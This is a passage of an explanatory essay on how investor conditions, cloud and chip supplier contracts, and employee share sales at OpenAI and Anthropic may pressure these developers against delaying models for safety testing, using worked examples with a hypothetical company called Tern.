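The case against starts from the same wording. A nonprofit that controls an AI company is useful for safety mainly because it can turn down profitable choices, including moving faster. SoftBank had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but under its terms, directors who wanted a few more months to negotiate what the nonprofit should keep would have risked $20 billion. This gave SoftBank strong influence that a list of OpenAI's directors and voting shares would not have shown.

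The dates fit the view that the condition hurried OpenAI, but they don't prove it. SoftBank may have asked only for something OpenAI's managers already wanted, in which case the condition mainly gave them an argument to use with anyone who hesitated. The deadline could also have helped those whose consent OpenAI needed, since they could have asked for more as December approached.

SoftBank's next deal with OpenAI also pays in parts, but on fixed dates. In February 2026 SoftBank promised another $30 billion, subject only to what its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) called "customary closing conditions". It paid the second $10 billion on 1 July, having borrowed that amount the same day, and planned to pay the third on 1 October, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). This schedule gave SoftBank time to find the cash and required nothing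 new from OpenAI. Anyone who reads that an investor will pay "in tranches" should therefore check whether the next payment depends on an event or only on a date.

### Revenue targets, computing capacity and a listing

In April 2026 Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic at a $350 billion valuation, and another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic published the contracts when it filed for its listing in October. The targets concern revenue, but Anthropic blacked out the figures, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

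Amazon paid $5 billion that same month and promised up to $20 billion more. The filing shows that Amazon pays in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO: Alphabet Set To Become Largest Shareholder* (2026). Anthropic blacked out those thresholds too. CNBC described the conditions as "commercial milestones", according to Smalera, which most readers would take to mean sales rather than computing capacity.

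Press accounts also disagree about how much Amazon still has to pay. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* gives $13 billion invested and an option on another $20 billion, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) gives $18 billion invested and up to $15 billion to come. Both pairs add up to $33 billion. The difference is probably the $5 billion that Amazon put into Anthropic's May round, which left $15 billion of a $20 billion facility, according to Amazon's quarterly report as summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

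Google's conditional money has also shrunk. By October it was $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times, and any shares Google bought at the listing, up to $10 billion, would reduce it by the same amount. Google bought the full $10 billion, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, a Russian report that cites the technology site TechCrunch. Only about $10 billion of the original $30 billion should therefore remain.

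As thezvi explained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Google and Amazon hold Anthropic stock that gains a vote only when they sell it, and Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer. Kaplan and Stromberg found that in venture contracts of the 1990s, by contrast, investors with voting and board majorities were also more likely to hold back money until a company met its targets. Google and Amazon have conditions on their payments without that control, so their votes alone don't show their influence over Anthropic.

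The contracts also cap Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap. Sostav puts Amazon's stake at 14.7% after the listing, which exceeds the cap unless the contract counts shares differently. Published stake figures are not always comparable. In June, Fortune (2026) put Google's stake at roughly 14%, based on court documents, while Bloomberg calculated at least 6.6% in October. Bloomberg's figure leaves out Google's 2022 investment, made when Anthropic was worth far less.

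Amazon's conditional $35 billion investment in OpenAI depends on a public listing or a technological milestone. The Information reported in February that the milestone under discussion was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Because the term is loosely defined, it matters who decides whether OpenAI has achieved it.

### What a safety delay would cost

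Suppose an investor has promised to invest $300 million in Tern, at $40 a share, once its run-rate revenue reaches $1 billion. Tern expects to reach that target in October, but holding back its new model for six months of safety testing would delay it until April. If the promise has no deadline, Tern gets the money six months late, and borrowing $300 million at 9% to cover the gap would cost $13.5 million. If the promise lapses on 31 December, Tern loses the whole investment. Readers therefore need to know the deadline as well as the target to estimate what the delay would cost.

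If the promise lapses, Tern loses the money but keeps the 7.5 million shares it would have handed over. If other investors now pay $60 a share, Tern can raise the same $300 million by selling 5 million shares, leaving it better off than under the old deal. If the price has fallen to $20, Tern has to sell 15 million. So a missed condition hurts most when a company is already doing badly and new investors are scarce, which is also when managers would find it hardest to hold back a product.

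| Promise | Money at stake | Condition | If the developer holds back a model for safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank to OpenAI, 2025 | $20bn | New structure by about the end of 2025 | No effect, but a slower restructuring could have cost the whole sum |
| Google to Anthropic, 2026 | $30bn at first, about $10bn now | Revenue targets | Payment comes later, or never if there is a deadline |
| Amazon to Anthropic, 2026 | $15bn | Computing capacity | No effect while capacity keeps growing |
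| Amazon to OpenAI, 2026 | $35bn | Listing or AGI | Payment waits if the delay postpones either |
| SoftBank to OpenAI, 2026 | none | Fixed dates | No effect |

Google's condition comes closest to a direct penalty for caution, since a model that Anthropic holds back earns nothing. But the condition has come to matter much less within a year. Before the April deals, Anthropic had roughly $50 billion, counting its cash at the end of 2025 and the February round, so the $30 billion was a very large sum. The remaining $10 billion is about 5% of Anthropic's June cash and listing proceeds combined, so missing it would be a minor setback.

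Anthropic seems to take a similar view, since the rule that allowed it to black out the targets covers only information that a company treats as both confidential and not material, as Rijo explained. The targets may also have become easier to meet, because Anthropic's run rate rose from about $30 billion early in the second quarter (InterCapital, 2026) to $81 billion by the end of October.

Amazon's condition rewards Anthropic for expanding its computing supply, however it uses that supply. Anthropic could keep a finished model from customers for months and still collect each $5 billion payment, but slowing the growth of its computing would delay the money. The terms therefore do little to discourage delaying a release for safety reasons, but they do discourage a slower build-up of the capacity for training larger models. Anthropic must also spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by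 April 2036 and pay any shortfall, so a pause would not reduce that bill.

The $35 billion matters much more to OpenAI, because it would cover about ten and a half months of the company's expected 2027 cash burn of $40 billion. By postponing its listing until 2027, OpenAI has already accepted a wait for this money, unless it reaches the AGI milestone first. When it made that choice, it still had tens of billions to come from its other investors. A developer with six months of cash left would find waiting far harder.

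OpenAI could also collect the $35 billion without a listing by reaching AGI, a level of capability that many safety researchers want developers to approach slowly, or by persuading Amazon that it has done so. Unlike a revenue target, this condition pushes managers to build more powerful models rather than increase sales. Amazon could weaken that incentive by waiving the condition or agreeing to a later date, but then OpenAI would owe it a favour.

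### Influence that no contract records

Investors also apply informal pressure by phoning chief executives, and filings don't record those calls. The clearest sign that informal pressure can work came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman and he returned within days, although Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on that board.

When a report says that investors privately urged a company to launch sooner or settle a dispute, the first thing to find out is what they could withhold if the company refused. Amazon could be slow to agree that Anthropic had met a capacity milestone, or give Anthropic less attention as a customer, while a pension fund with the same number of shares has nothing comparable to withhold. Cloud companies that invest in Anthropic can also see its prices and commercial terms, which could affect how they allocate computing, according to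 Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

Investors' influence also depends on how easily the company could replace them. In September 2025 Anthropic sought $5 billion and raised $13 billion, with at least 19 named investors, and Weber and Renbarger thought it could have raised more. An investor who complained then about a delayed model risked losing its place in the next round to someone more patient. OpenAI is in a weaker position in early December 2026 because its current round is smaller and slower than it had planned, so what an investor tells it privately probably carries more weight than it would have in March.

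Managers may also take investors' likely reactions into account without being lobbied. A chief executive who expects to ask the same funds for $20 billion next year can guess how they would react to a long pause. Investors then influence the decision without contacting the company, and a journalist who asks whether anyone lobbied it will truthfully be told that nobody did. Internal papers might reveal this influence, for example if a plan to delay a model includes an estimate of the effect on the next fundraising.

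## Judging investors who also supply chips and cloud computing

A pension fund that owns part of a developer earns money only if the shares rise or pay dividends. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic and also rent it the computers that train and run Claude, so they also earn money from its spending. They are strategic investors, which sell to, buy from or compete with the company they invest in. Their interests as owners and as sellers can differ.

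### How the money goes round

Suppose a cloud company buys 12.5 million new shares in Tern at $40 each, for $500 million. At the same time, Tern agrees to spend $800 million on that company's computing over four years.

1. Tern receives the $500 million.
2. Tern pays the cloud company $200 million a year, which the cloud company reports as sales. If the computing costs $120 million a year to provide, the cloud company's yearly profit is $80 million.
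3. A year later, other investors buy Tern shares at $60. The cloud company's stake is now worth $750 million, so it reports a $250 million gain without having sold a share.

Critics call this circular financing because Tern can pay its bills for the first two and a half years with the cloud company's own $500 million. The sales are real, since Tern uses the machines, but they are weak evidence that anyone else wants the computing power.

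*Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Amazon valued its first $8 billion of investment in Anthropic at roughly $74 billion. Amazon reported $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, including $12.3 billion from marking up its holding after the February round. Like any other shareholder, Amazon has a reason to want Anthropic's next valuation to be higher.

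Amazon's interests differ from other shareholders' when a developer decides how much to spend. Suppose Tern spends an extra $100 million on computing for a model that turns out to be useless. A pension fund with 10% of Tern loses about $10 million. A cloud company that owns 10% and supplies the computing also loses $10 million on its shares, but at a 40% profit margin it earns $40 million on the sale. It gains overall whenever its profit margin on the computing is larger than its percentage stake in the developer. Tern's directors should therefore be more sceptical of a supplier than of a pension fund when either urges them to build more.

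A supplier also loses less if the developer fails. If Tern collapsed after two years, the cloud company would have $160 million of computing profit to set against its $500 million investment, and it could rent the machines to someone else. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, quotes an internal document in which one cloud company made this point. The report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw their investment and their computing contract as linked, although at least one had said publicly that separate teams handled the two. One company listed a large cloud contract first among its reasons for the partnership.

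The size of the contract relative to the investment shows how circular a deal is:

| Deal | Invested or promised | Developer's spending commitment | Spending per dollar invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic, 2023 | $4bn | $4bn | $1.00 |
| Google and Anthropic, by early 2025 | $2.55bn | at least $3bn | $1.20 |
| Amazon and Anthropic, 2026 | $18bn | at least $110bn | $6.10 |
| Google and Anthropic, 2026 | $23bn | at least $121bn | $5.30 |
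| Microsoft and Anthropic, 2026 | $5bn | at least $45bn | $9.00 |
| Amazon and OpenAI, 2026 | $50bn | $100bn added to an earlier contract | $2.00 |

In 2023, Amazon's investment could have paid for everything Anthropic had promised to buy from Amazon. Now the investment would cover about a sixth of those purchases, and the rest of the money has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors. Circular financing is therefore a weaker criticism of Anthropic's deals than it was three years ago. The criticism applies better to Amazon's deal with OpenAI, although $35 billion of the $50 billion Amazon promised is conditional.

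The suppliers have also come to depend on the developers. In the spring, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the $2 trillion of signed future business at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*, which cited The Information. Oracle's shares had fallen 45% since the previous September, after it announced a $300 billion contract with OpenAI. A supplier in that position has reason to keep a developer growing and to rescue it if it struggles.

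### What Anthropic owes each supplier

Anthropic's largest contracts differ mainly in how easily it can leave them:

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Average per year | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5bn | Anthropic must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | at least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0bn | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
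| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7bn | A breach by Microsoft, or any block of capacity it has not delivered |
| Broadcom | $125.2bn | Five years | $25bn | Largely none |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | – | – | Largely cancellable on 90 days' notice, under an earlier draft |

The figures for the three cloud companies come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which uses the amended filing of 2 November. Google's minimum had been $114.5 billion in the version Anthropic published a week earlier. Anthropic also expects to pay Google and other providers another $125–150 billion for chips that will arrive between 2028 and 2031.

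The three cloud minimums total an average of about $34 billion a year, half of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's computing costs grew 77%, to $9.86 billion, while its revenue grew 47%.

The spending minimums can make additional computing free. If Anthropic has used only $90 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it must still pay the other $20 billion, so extra use costs nothing until the total reaches $110 billion. This is true for safety experiments as well as products. For now, though, customers want more computing than Anthropic can supply, so an experiment takes capacity away from paying users. Safety teams would benefit from the free computing mainly if growth slowed, and managers would then be looking to cut other costs, including staff.

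Anthropic depends on the same companies for sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their own cloud customers, send the bills, keep a fee and pass on the rest. In 2023 these sales made up only 11% of Anthropic's revenue, but by the first half of 2026 their share had reached 48%, or about $7.8 billion, Hindustan Times reported. Fees to all sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, so the cloud companies probably kept up to about a third of what their customers paid. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 58% of its revenue on computing, much of it from the same three companies.

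### Paying chip rent with IOUs

Broadcom, which helps Google design its AI chips, lends to Anthropic as well as supplying it. Under an agreement dated 31 March 2026, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of its chip rent by giving Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later. Broadcom never hands over cash. Each quarter it adds the interest to the debt, as Rijo explained, at 9% a year for notes that Anthropic issues in normal conditions and 13% for those it issues in a "Breach Period". Nobody has to pay until a note falls due, but the debt grows. For $1 billion of unpaid rent:

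| Time since the note | Owed at 9% | Owed at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.09bn | $1.14bn |
| 3 years | $1.31bn | $1.47bn |
| 5 years | $1.56bn | $1.90bn |

If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion evenly over five years at 9% interest and repaid nothing, it would owe about $52 billion at the end. The notes are convertible, so Broadcom may be able to take shares instead of repayment. Outsiders can't easily work out how much of the company Broadcom might own, because Anthropic redacted several conversion prices in its contracts.

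The notes could cover about a third of the rent on this lease, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. In a year when sales disappointed, Anthropic could therefore delay paying about $8 billion without asking new investors for money. The notes would protect it much less in a crisis, because if Anthropic misses certain payments or breaks certain other terms, much of the lease could fall due at once and its right to pay with notes could shrink at the same time.

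The 9% that Broadcom charges on the notes looks like what other lenders would charge Anthropic, so Broadcom doesn't seem to be subsidising its customer. Broadcom also guarantees most of a separate $36 billion debt deal that pays for Google chips leased to Anthropic. Semafor reported that lenders wanted 4.75–5% on the $31 billion that Broadcom guaranteed, and 8.75–9%, close to the rate on the notes, on the $4.6 billion that depended on Anthropic alone. The guarantee therefore saves about $1.2 billion a year in interest at the start.

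Anthropic may never use the notes. It did not expect to issue any before its listing, which then raised more than the notes could provide. Broadcom has an interest in Anthropic's growth even without them. James reports in *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027* that the bank Mizuho estimated Broadcom would earn $42 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2027. That is more than a third of the $115 billion that Broadcom expects from AI chips in its 2027 financial year. Broadcom told its own investors that Anthropic's use of the TPU capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success", a phrase from its April agreement that Cape Fear Advisors quotes in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.

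### OpenAI's suppliers

OpenAI used to depend on one supplier far more than Anthropic does. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and was for years its only cloud provider. Using leaked accounts, Cape Fear Advisors reported in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Microsoft received about 81% of what OpenAI spent directly on providing its services in 2025, and close to half of OpenAI's total costs of $34 billion. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models to its own customers. It used to give OpenAI 20% of that revenue but now keeps all of it, according to The Decoder.

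OpenAI has since spread its purchases across more suppliers. Besides its larger contract with Amazon, it has agreed to take 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. It still rents many Nvidia chips through cloud companies, so Nvidia earns money from OpenAI's growth whichever cloud company wins the contract. Nvidia also promised $10 billion to Anthropic in late 2025. A chip maker that supplies both developers has little reason to care if one loses customers to the other, but it would lose sales if both slowed down.

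### Influence without votes

Anthropic's prospectus describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Each role gives them a different kind of influence that does not depend on votes.

Control over supply is the most important advantage of investors who also provide chips and cloud computing. Anthropic told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming". OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and the FTC's staff found signs that the move was still under way 17 months later. Developers who use Amazon's or Google's own chips also have to rewrite some of their software to switch to different ones. A supplier can use this advantage without cutting anyone off, by deciding who gets scarce new chips first. Anthropic warned that Broadcom's double role as supplier and lender creates "potential conflicts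 of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to computing.

Control over distribution can affect when and how a developer releases a model. In at least one partnership that the FTC's staff studied, the developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud equal to those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model on its own service first. Such a term could hinder a cautious launch, in which a developer first offers a model only through its own service so that it can watch for misuse. The FTC did not name the partnership, and its documents ran only to September 2024, so the term may no longer apply.

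Suppliers also learn things that ordinary shareholders don't. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and a document showed that a cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. A supplier can therefore notice a delayed launch early, and may profit from it by promoting its own model. In 2024 Amazon also had a formal right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, according to *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority.

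### What the competition authorities found

The CMA examined three of these partnerships and referred none for a full investigation, but its findings on influence differed. It found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI and that Google had none over Anthropic, and it left open whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened the Microsoft case after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and he returned, possibly with Microsoft's help. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. Microsoft had no right to appoint a director. The CMA considered Microsoft's investment, its supply of computing and its rights to OpenAI's technology, and gave particular weight to recent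 changes that had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for computing. Microsoft accepted that it had acquired material influence in 2019, which was too long ago for the CMA to review. The CMA added that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

In the Amazon case, the CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, so a headline saying that the regulator "cleared" the deal is misleading if readers take it to mean that Amazon has no influence. The CMA lacked the power to act because Anthropic's yearly UK sales were no more than £70 million and the two companies together did not reach a 25% share of any UK market. Anthropic now takes in about $17 billion a quarter worldwide, so its UK sales have almost certainly passed £70 million.

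Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation either, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). In this case the CMA did conclude that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. The decision came in November 2024, before Google's much larger deals with Anthropic in 2026.

The FTC's staff described the contracts in more detail but did not judge whether they were legal. Two commissioners objected even to the staff's cautious list of possible harms. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. This is a fair objection to predictions about the whole industry, but it does not cast doubt on the contract terms the staff found. Neither authority examined whether suppliers influenced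 safety decisions.

### Whether suppliers add to the pressure

One view is that locked-in spending forces developers to grow, because a long delay to a new model cuts their revenue but not their bills. The suppliers also gain when computing use, Claude sales and share prices rise.

The opposite view is that suppliers are patient investors. Amazon has backed Anthropic since 2023, when Anthropic had little revenue, and has said its investment helps "spur entry and competition". Broadcom will wait for part of its rent. Guaranteed minimum spending also gives a supplier less reason to object to a pause. If Anthropic stopped training for six months, Amazon could still count on its $110 billion. If the minimum applies only to the ten-year total, Anthropic might also lose little on that contract, because it could use more computing later. An annual minimum would make the same pause much more expensive,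 so anyone reading such a contract should check whether the minimum is annual or covers the whole term.

Having several rival backers protects Anthropic from some demands. If Amazon wanted new Claude models before Google's customers could have them, Google would have a strong reason to object, and Anthropic could place its next order elsewhere. The CMA's reasoning about Microsoft supports this, since it counted OpenAI's other sources of computing against a finding that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. The protection is weaker for existing contracts, because moving $1 billion of work from Amazon to Google doesn't reduce the minimum Anthropic must spend with Amazon.

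Competition among suppliers also does little to reduce the pressure on a developer to grow. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom compete to supply Anthropic, but all four earn more if it buys more computing, so none has a commercial reason to argue for a slower pace.

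## Judging an employee share sale

Employees have influence over a frontier AI developer because it needs them to build and test its models, and they often learn of safety problems before outsiders do. At Anthropic, they also vote on some special matters through what thezvi describes as Class E shares. Much of their pay comes in shares, so the terms on which they can sell those shares affect what they lose if the company delays a product and what they risk by objecting or resigning.

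Early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold an estimated $14 billion of shares in the five years to June 2026, according to Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*. OpenAI had held at least eight sales, which paid its staff more than $9 billion. The best-documented sales had quite different terms:

| Sale | Buyer | Sold | Valuation | Who could sell | Most each could sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
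| OpenAI, late 2024 | SoftBank | $1.5bn | $157bn | Holders of shares granted over two years earlier | $10m |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic | Several hundred million dollars | $61.5bn | Staff with two years' service | 20% of their shares, up to $2m |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Outside investors | $6.6bn | $500bn | Staff who had held shares for over two years | $30m |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Outside investors | $4.7bn | about $350bn | Staff with a year's service | – |
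| OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | about $7bn | $852bn | Current and former staff | – |

Google DeepMind's staff have less need of such sales, because Alphabet's shares trade on a stock exchange.

### Who buys, and at what price

In February 2026 Anthropic lined up $5–6 billion from outside investors to buy shares held by its staff, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. Staff and other eligible holders sold less than that: 179.9 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion, by the time the sale closed in April, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reported from the prospectus. At the November listing price of $83, those shares were worth $14.9 billion, so the sellers missed a gain of about $10.3 billion, which went to the new investors.

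OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of its shares in August 2026. If the number of shares barely changed before new investors bought in at the $1.25 trillion valuation in November, the repurchased shares were by then worth about $10.3 billion. The remaining holders, including employees who had kept their shares, gained the $3.3 billion difference.

OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was just over $1 billion a week, so the buyback cost as much as nearly seven weeks of losses. Anyone estimating OpenAI's runway should allow for further buybacks. Pay in shares uses cash if the company later buys the shares back, though analysts often leave it out as a non-cash expense.

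Companies usually set the price of an employee share sale to match their latest funding round. In 2024 SoftBank paid OpenAI's staff $210 a share, which was at the same valuation as the round two months earlier. Using the last round's price avoids a dispute over what the shares are worth, but that price can be out of date. Anthropic's staff sold in April at the February price, and in May new investors paid about 2.4 times as much. An employee deciding whether to sell therefore has reason to ask whether the company is already negotiating another round. OpenAI has told its staff that the law requires it to share certain information with everyone in a tender offer, and that it had previously disclosed unannounced details of its dealings with Microsoft.

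A staff sale can also raise the valuation that the company is expected to match or exceed later. OpenAI's October 2025 sale valued it at $500 billion, up from $300 billion earlier that year. Investors in its next primary round would ask why they should pay more than the staff had accepted, and employees who had kept their shares would see any lower price as a loss.

### Who may sell, and how much

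Roughly 400 current and former employees could take part in OpenAI's 2024 sale, according to *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge* (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI had more than 2,000 employees at the time, so at least four in five of them could not sell, mainly because of the two-year rule. The rule rewards people for staying, but it also gives someone who has been there for 22 months a reason to avoid a dispute with managers until they reach two years.

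Anthropic's one-year rule in 2026 was more generous, but it still excluded many employees because the company was hiring so fast. Its workforce grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, to 5,300. More than 60% of those employees had therefore joined within the previous year and had been too new to sell in April. They had more reason to worry about the share price than colleagues who had already sold some shares.

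The limit on each person's sale determines whose exposure to the share price falls. Suppose one employee holds $1 million of shares, another $20 million and a senior manager $500 million. A $10 million limit lets the first employee sell everything and the second sell half, but the manager can sell only 2%. If the limit were instead 20% of each holding, all three could reduce their exposure by up to 20%. A dollar limit therefore reduces junior staff's exposure the most and barely changes that of the people who approve launches. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in court that he owned shares worth roughly $30 billion. The $30 million limit would let him sell about 0.1% of them.

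Investors asked OpenAI to raise the per-person limit from $10 million to $30 million for the October 2025 sale, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal. About 75 of the more than 600 participants sold the full $30 million. They received about $2.25 billion in all, a third of the sale's total, while the other participants averaged at most about $8 million each.

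*OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) described a sale of about $6 billion. OpenAI later authorised $10.3 billion, and staff sold about two-thirds of that. People inside OpenAI took the low turnout as a vote of confidence in the company, according to CNBC's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025). They may be right, although tax or plans to sell later would also explain the low turnout. Even if they are right, it is not good news for safety, because confident employees who keep their shares have more to lose from a delay that lowers the price.

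Regular sales also make a private company easier to work for. Employees may owe tax on shares that they cannot yet sell, and rivals try to hire them away. Meta has reportedly offered top researchers nine-figure packages. A company whose staff can raise cash this way has less reason to hurry to list on the stock market, and OpenAI postponed its listing after the August buyback. But Wilson reported that Ken Smythe, who runs a firm that trades private shares, called such sales "just a release valve" and argued that companies still have an incentive to list.

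### One employee sells a fifth

An engineer at Tern has 250,000 shares that have vested, meaning that she has earned them and would normally keep them if she left. At $40 each they are worth $10 million. She sells a fifth of them for $2 million, before tax. Her position a year later depends on the share price:

| Tern's share price | If she had kept everything | After selling a fifth |
|---|---|---|
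| $0 | nothing | $2m |
| $20 | $5m | $6m |
| $40 | $10m | $10m |
| $80 | $20m | $18m |

Her worst case has improved from nothing to $2 million, which could pay for a home or several years without a salary. Her financial interest in Tern's growth has changed much less. If delaying a new model for safety tests would cut the share price by 10%, she would have lost $1 million before the sale and would still lose $800,000 after it.

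A fast-rising share price can soon restore the exposure that a sale removed. An Anthropic employee who held $10 million of shares in April 2026 and sold a fifth kept $8 million of shares, which were worth $25.6 million at the listing price in November. A 10% fall would then have cost the employee about $2.6 million, compared with $1 million before the sale.

The sale makes it easier for the engineer to leave. Suppose she also has $3 million of shares that will vest over the next three years. She loses them if she resigns, whether or not she has sold anything, but with $2 million in the bank she can more easily afford that loss.

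How much of her remaining $8 million she can sell after resigning depends on how Tern treats people who leave. If Tern holds another sale with a limit of $10 million for each current employee, she can sell all of it by staying. If leavers can sell only $2 million each, resigning leaves $6 million of her shares unsold, perhaps for years. If Tern bars leavers, resigning leaves all $8 million unsold. If leavers can sell on equal terms, resigning doesn't reduce how much of her vested stock she can sell. This rule could therefore matter more to her than whether she sold a fifth of her shares or half.

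### Whether a coming sale changes decisions

The best evidence on this comes from chief executives of listed companies. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) tests whether chief executives cut long-term investment when more of their shares are about to vest. Executives tend to sell when shares vest, so they should care more about the share price at that time. Boards mostly set vesting dates years in advance, so the dates are unlikely to depend on how many good projects the company has in a given quarter. Comparing quarters with more and less vesting is therefore better evidence of cause and effect than comparing executives who sold with those who didn't.

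The sample covered 26,724 company-quarters at American companies, using pay data for 2006 to 2010. In quarters when the value of vesting shares was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold $140,000 more in shares, and spending on research, buildings and equipment grew more slowly. The reduction was about $1.8 million a year at the median company, which had assets of $856 million. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic profit forecasts in those quarters, and chief executives sold shares soon afterward.

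Edmans and colleagues considered two innocent explanations. Boards might have timed the vesting for periods when they expected fewer good projects, but the result held when the researchers counted only shares granted at least two years earlier. Chief executives might also have been cutting waste. Other measures of efficiency did not improve, but the researchers could not rule this out because they knew how much companies invested, not whether the abandoned projects were good.

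The finding applies best to senior managers who both sell shares and decide when to launch a model. A researcher who sells $2 million of shares has no control over the company's budget or forecasts. Investors in AI developers also tend to reward heavy research spending, so a manager who wanted a higher share price before a sale would have little reason to cut that spending. Launching a product sooner or announcing higher revenue would do more to raise the price, and safety tests that delay a launch could suffer.

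There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect at AI developers. The link between vesting and investment was generally weaker at larger companies, younger companies and those with several big shareholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic fit all three descriptions. The chief executives' unvested stock was also about seven times the amount that vested in an average quarter, which limited how much long-term damage it made sense for them to do. AI staff who sell a fifth of their shares likewise keep most of their stake.

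Managers of a private company can influence employees through the timing of share sales, which fixed vesting dates don't allow. OpenAI told staff that it would try to hold a sale about once a year, depending on how the company and the market were doing. Delaying a launch for safety reasons could upset investors and postpone the next sale. Every eligible employee would then have a reason to dislike the delay, including those with no part in the launch decision.

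### The sale that was pending when OpenAI dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. At the time, OpenAI was preparing to let employees sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion. In at least two of OpenAI's early sales, current employees could each sell up to $10 million in shares. If the company had collapsed, the investors would have had little reason to complete the purchase.

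Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman and colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The share sale went ahead and ended in March 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024).

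The staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. Many of them were close to receiving more money from the share sale than they had ever had, and the board had put the sale at risk without explaining in detail why it removed him. An employee who privately agreed with the board would have had to weigh that view against the money.

But the pending sale explains at most part of the staff's resistance. More than nine in ten employees signed, almost certainly including people who had few or no shares they could sell. Many staff were loyal to Altman or angry at how the board had acted, and colleagues could see who had signed. Leaving for Microsoft would also have destroyed much of the value of the signatories' shares, so the threat made financial sense mainly if they expected the board to give in. The sale probably strengthened the staff's resistance, but there is no good way to measure by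 how much.

A board that might need to dismiss its chief executive should know whether an employee share sale is open or planned, who is buying, and whether the buyers can withdraw if the leadership changes. If they can, the directors could arrange another purchaser or promise a later sale before announcing the dismissal. Staff would then have one less reason to oppose the board.

### The exit papers

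In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. The agreement also forbade them to acknowledge that it existed, according to a passage from Piper's report that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested shares. In two cases that Vox reviewed, employees had seven days to sign before the papers expired.

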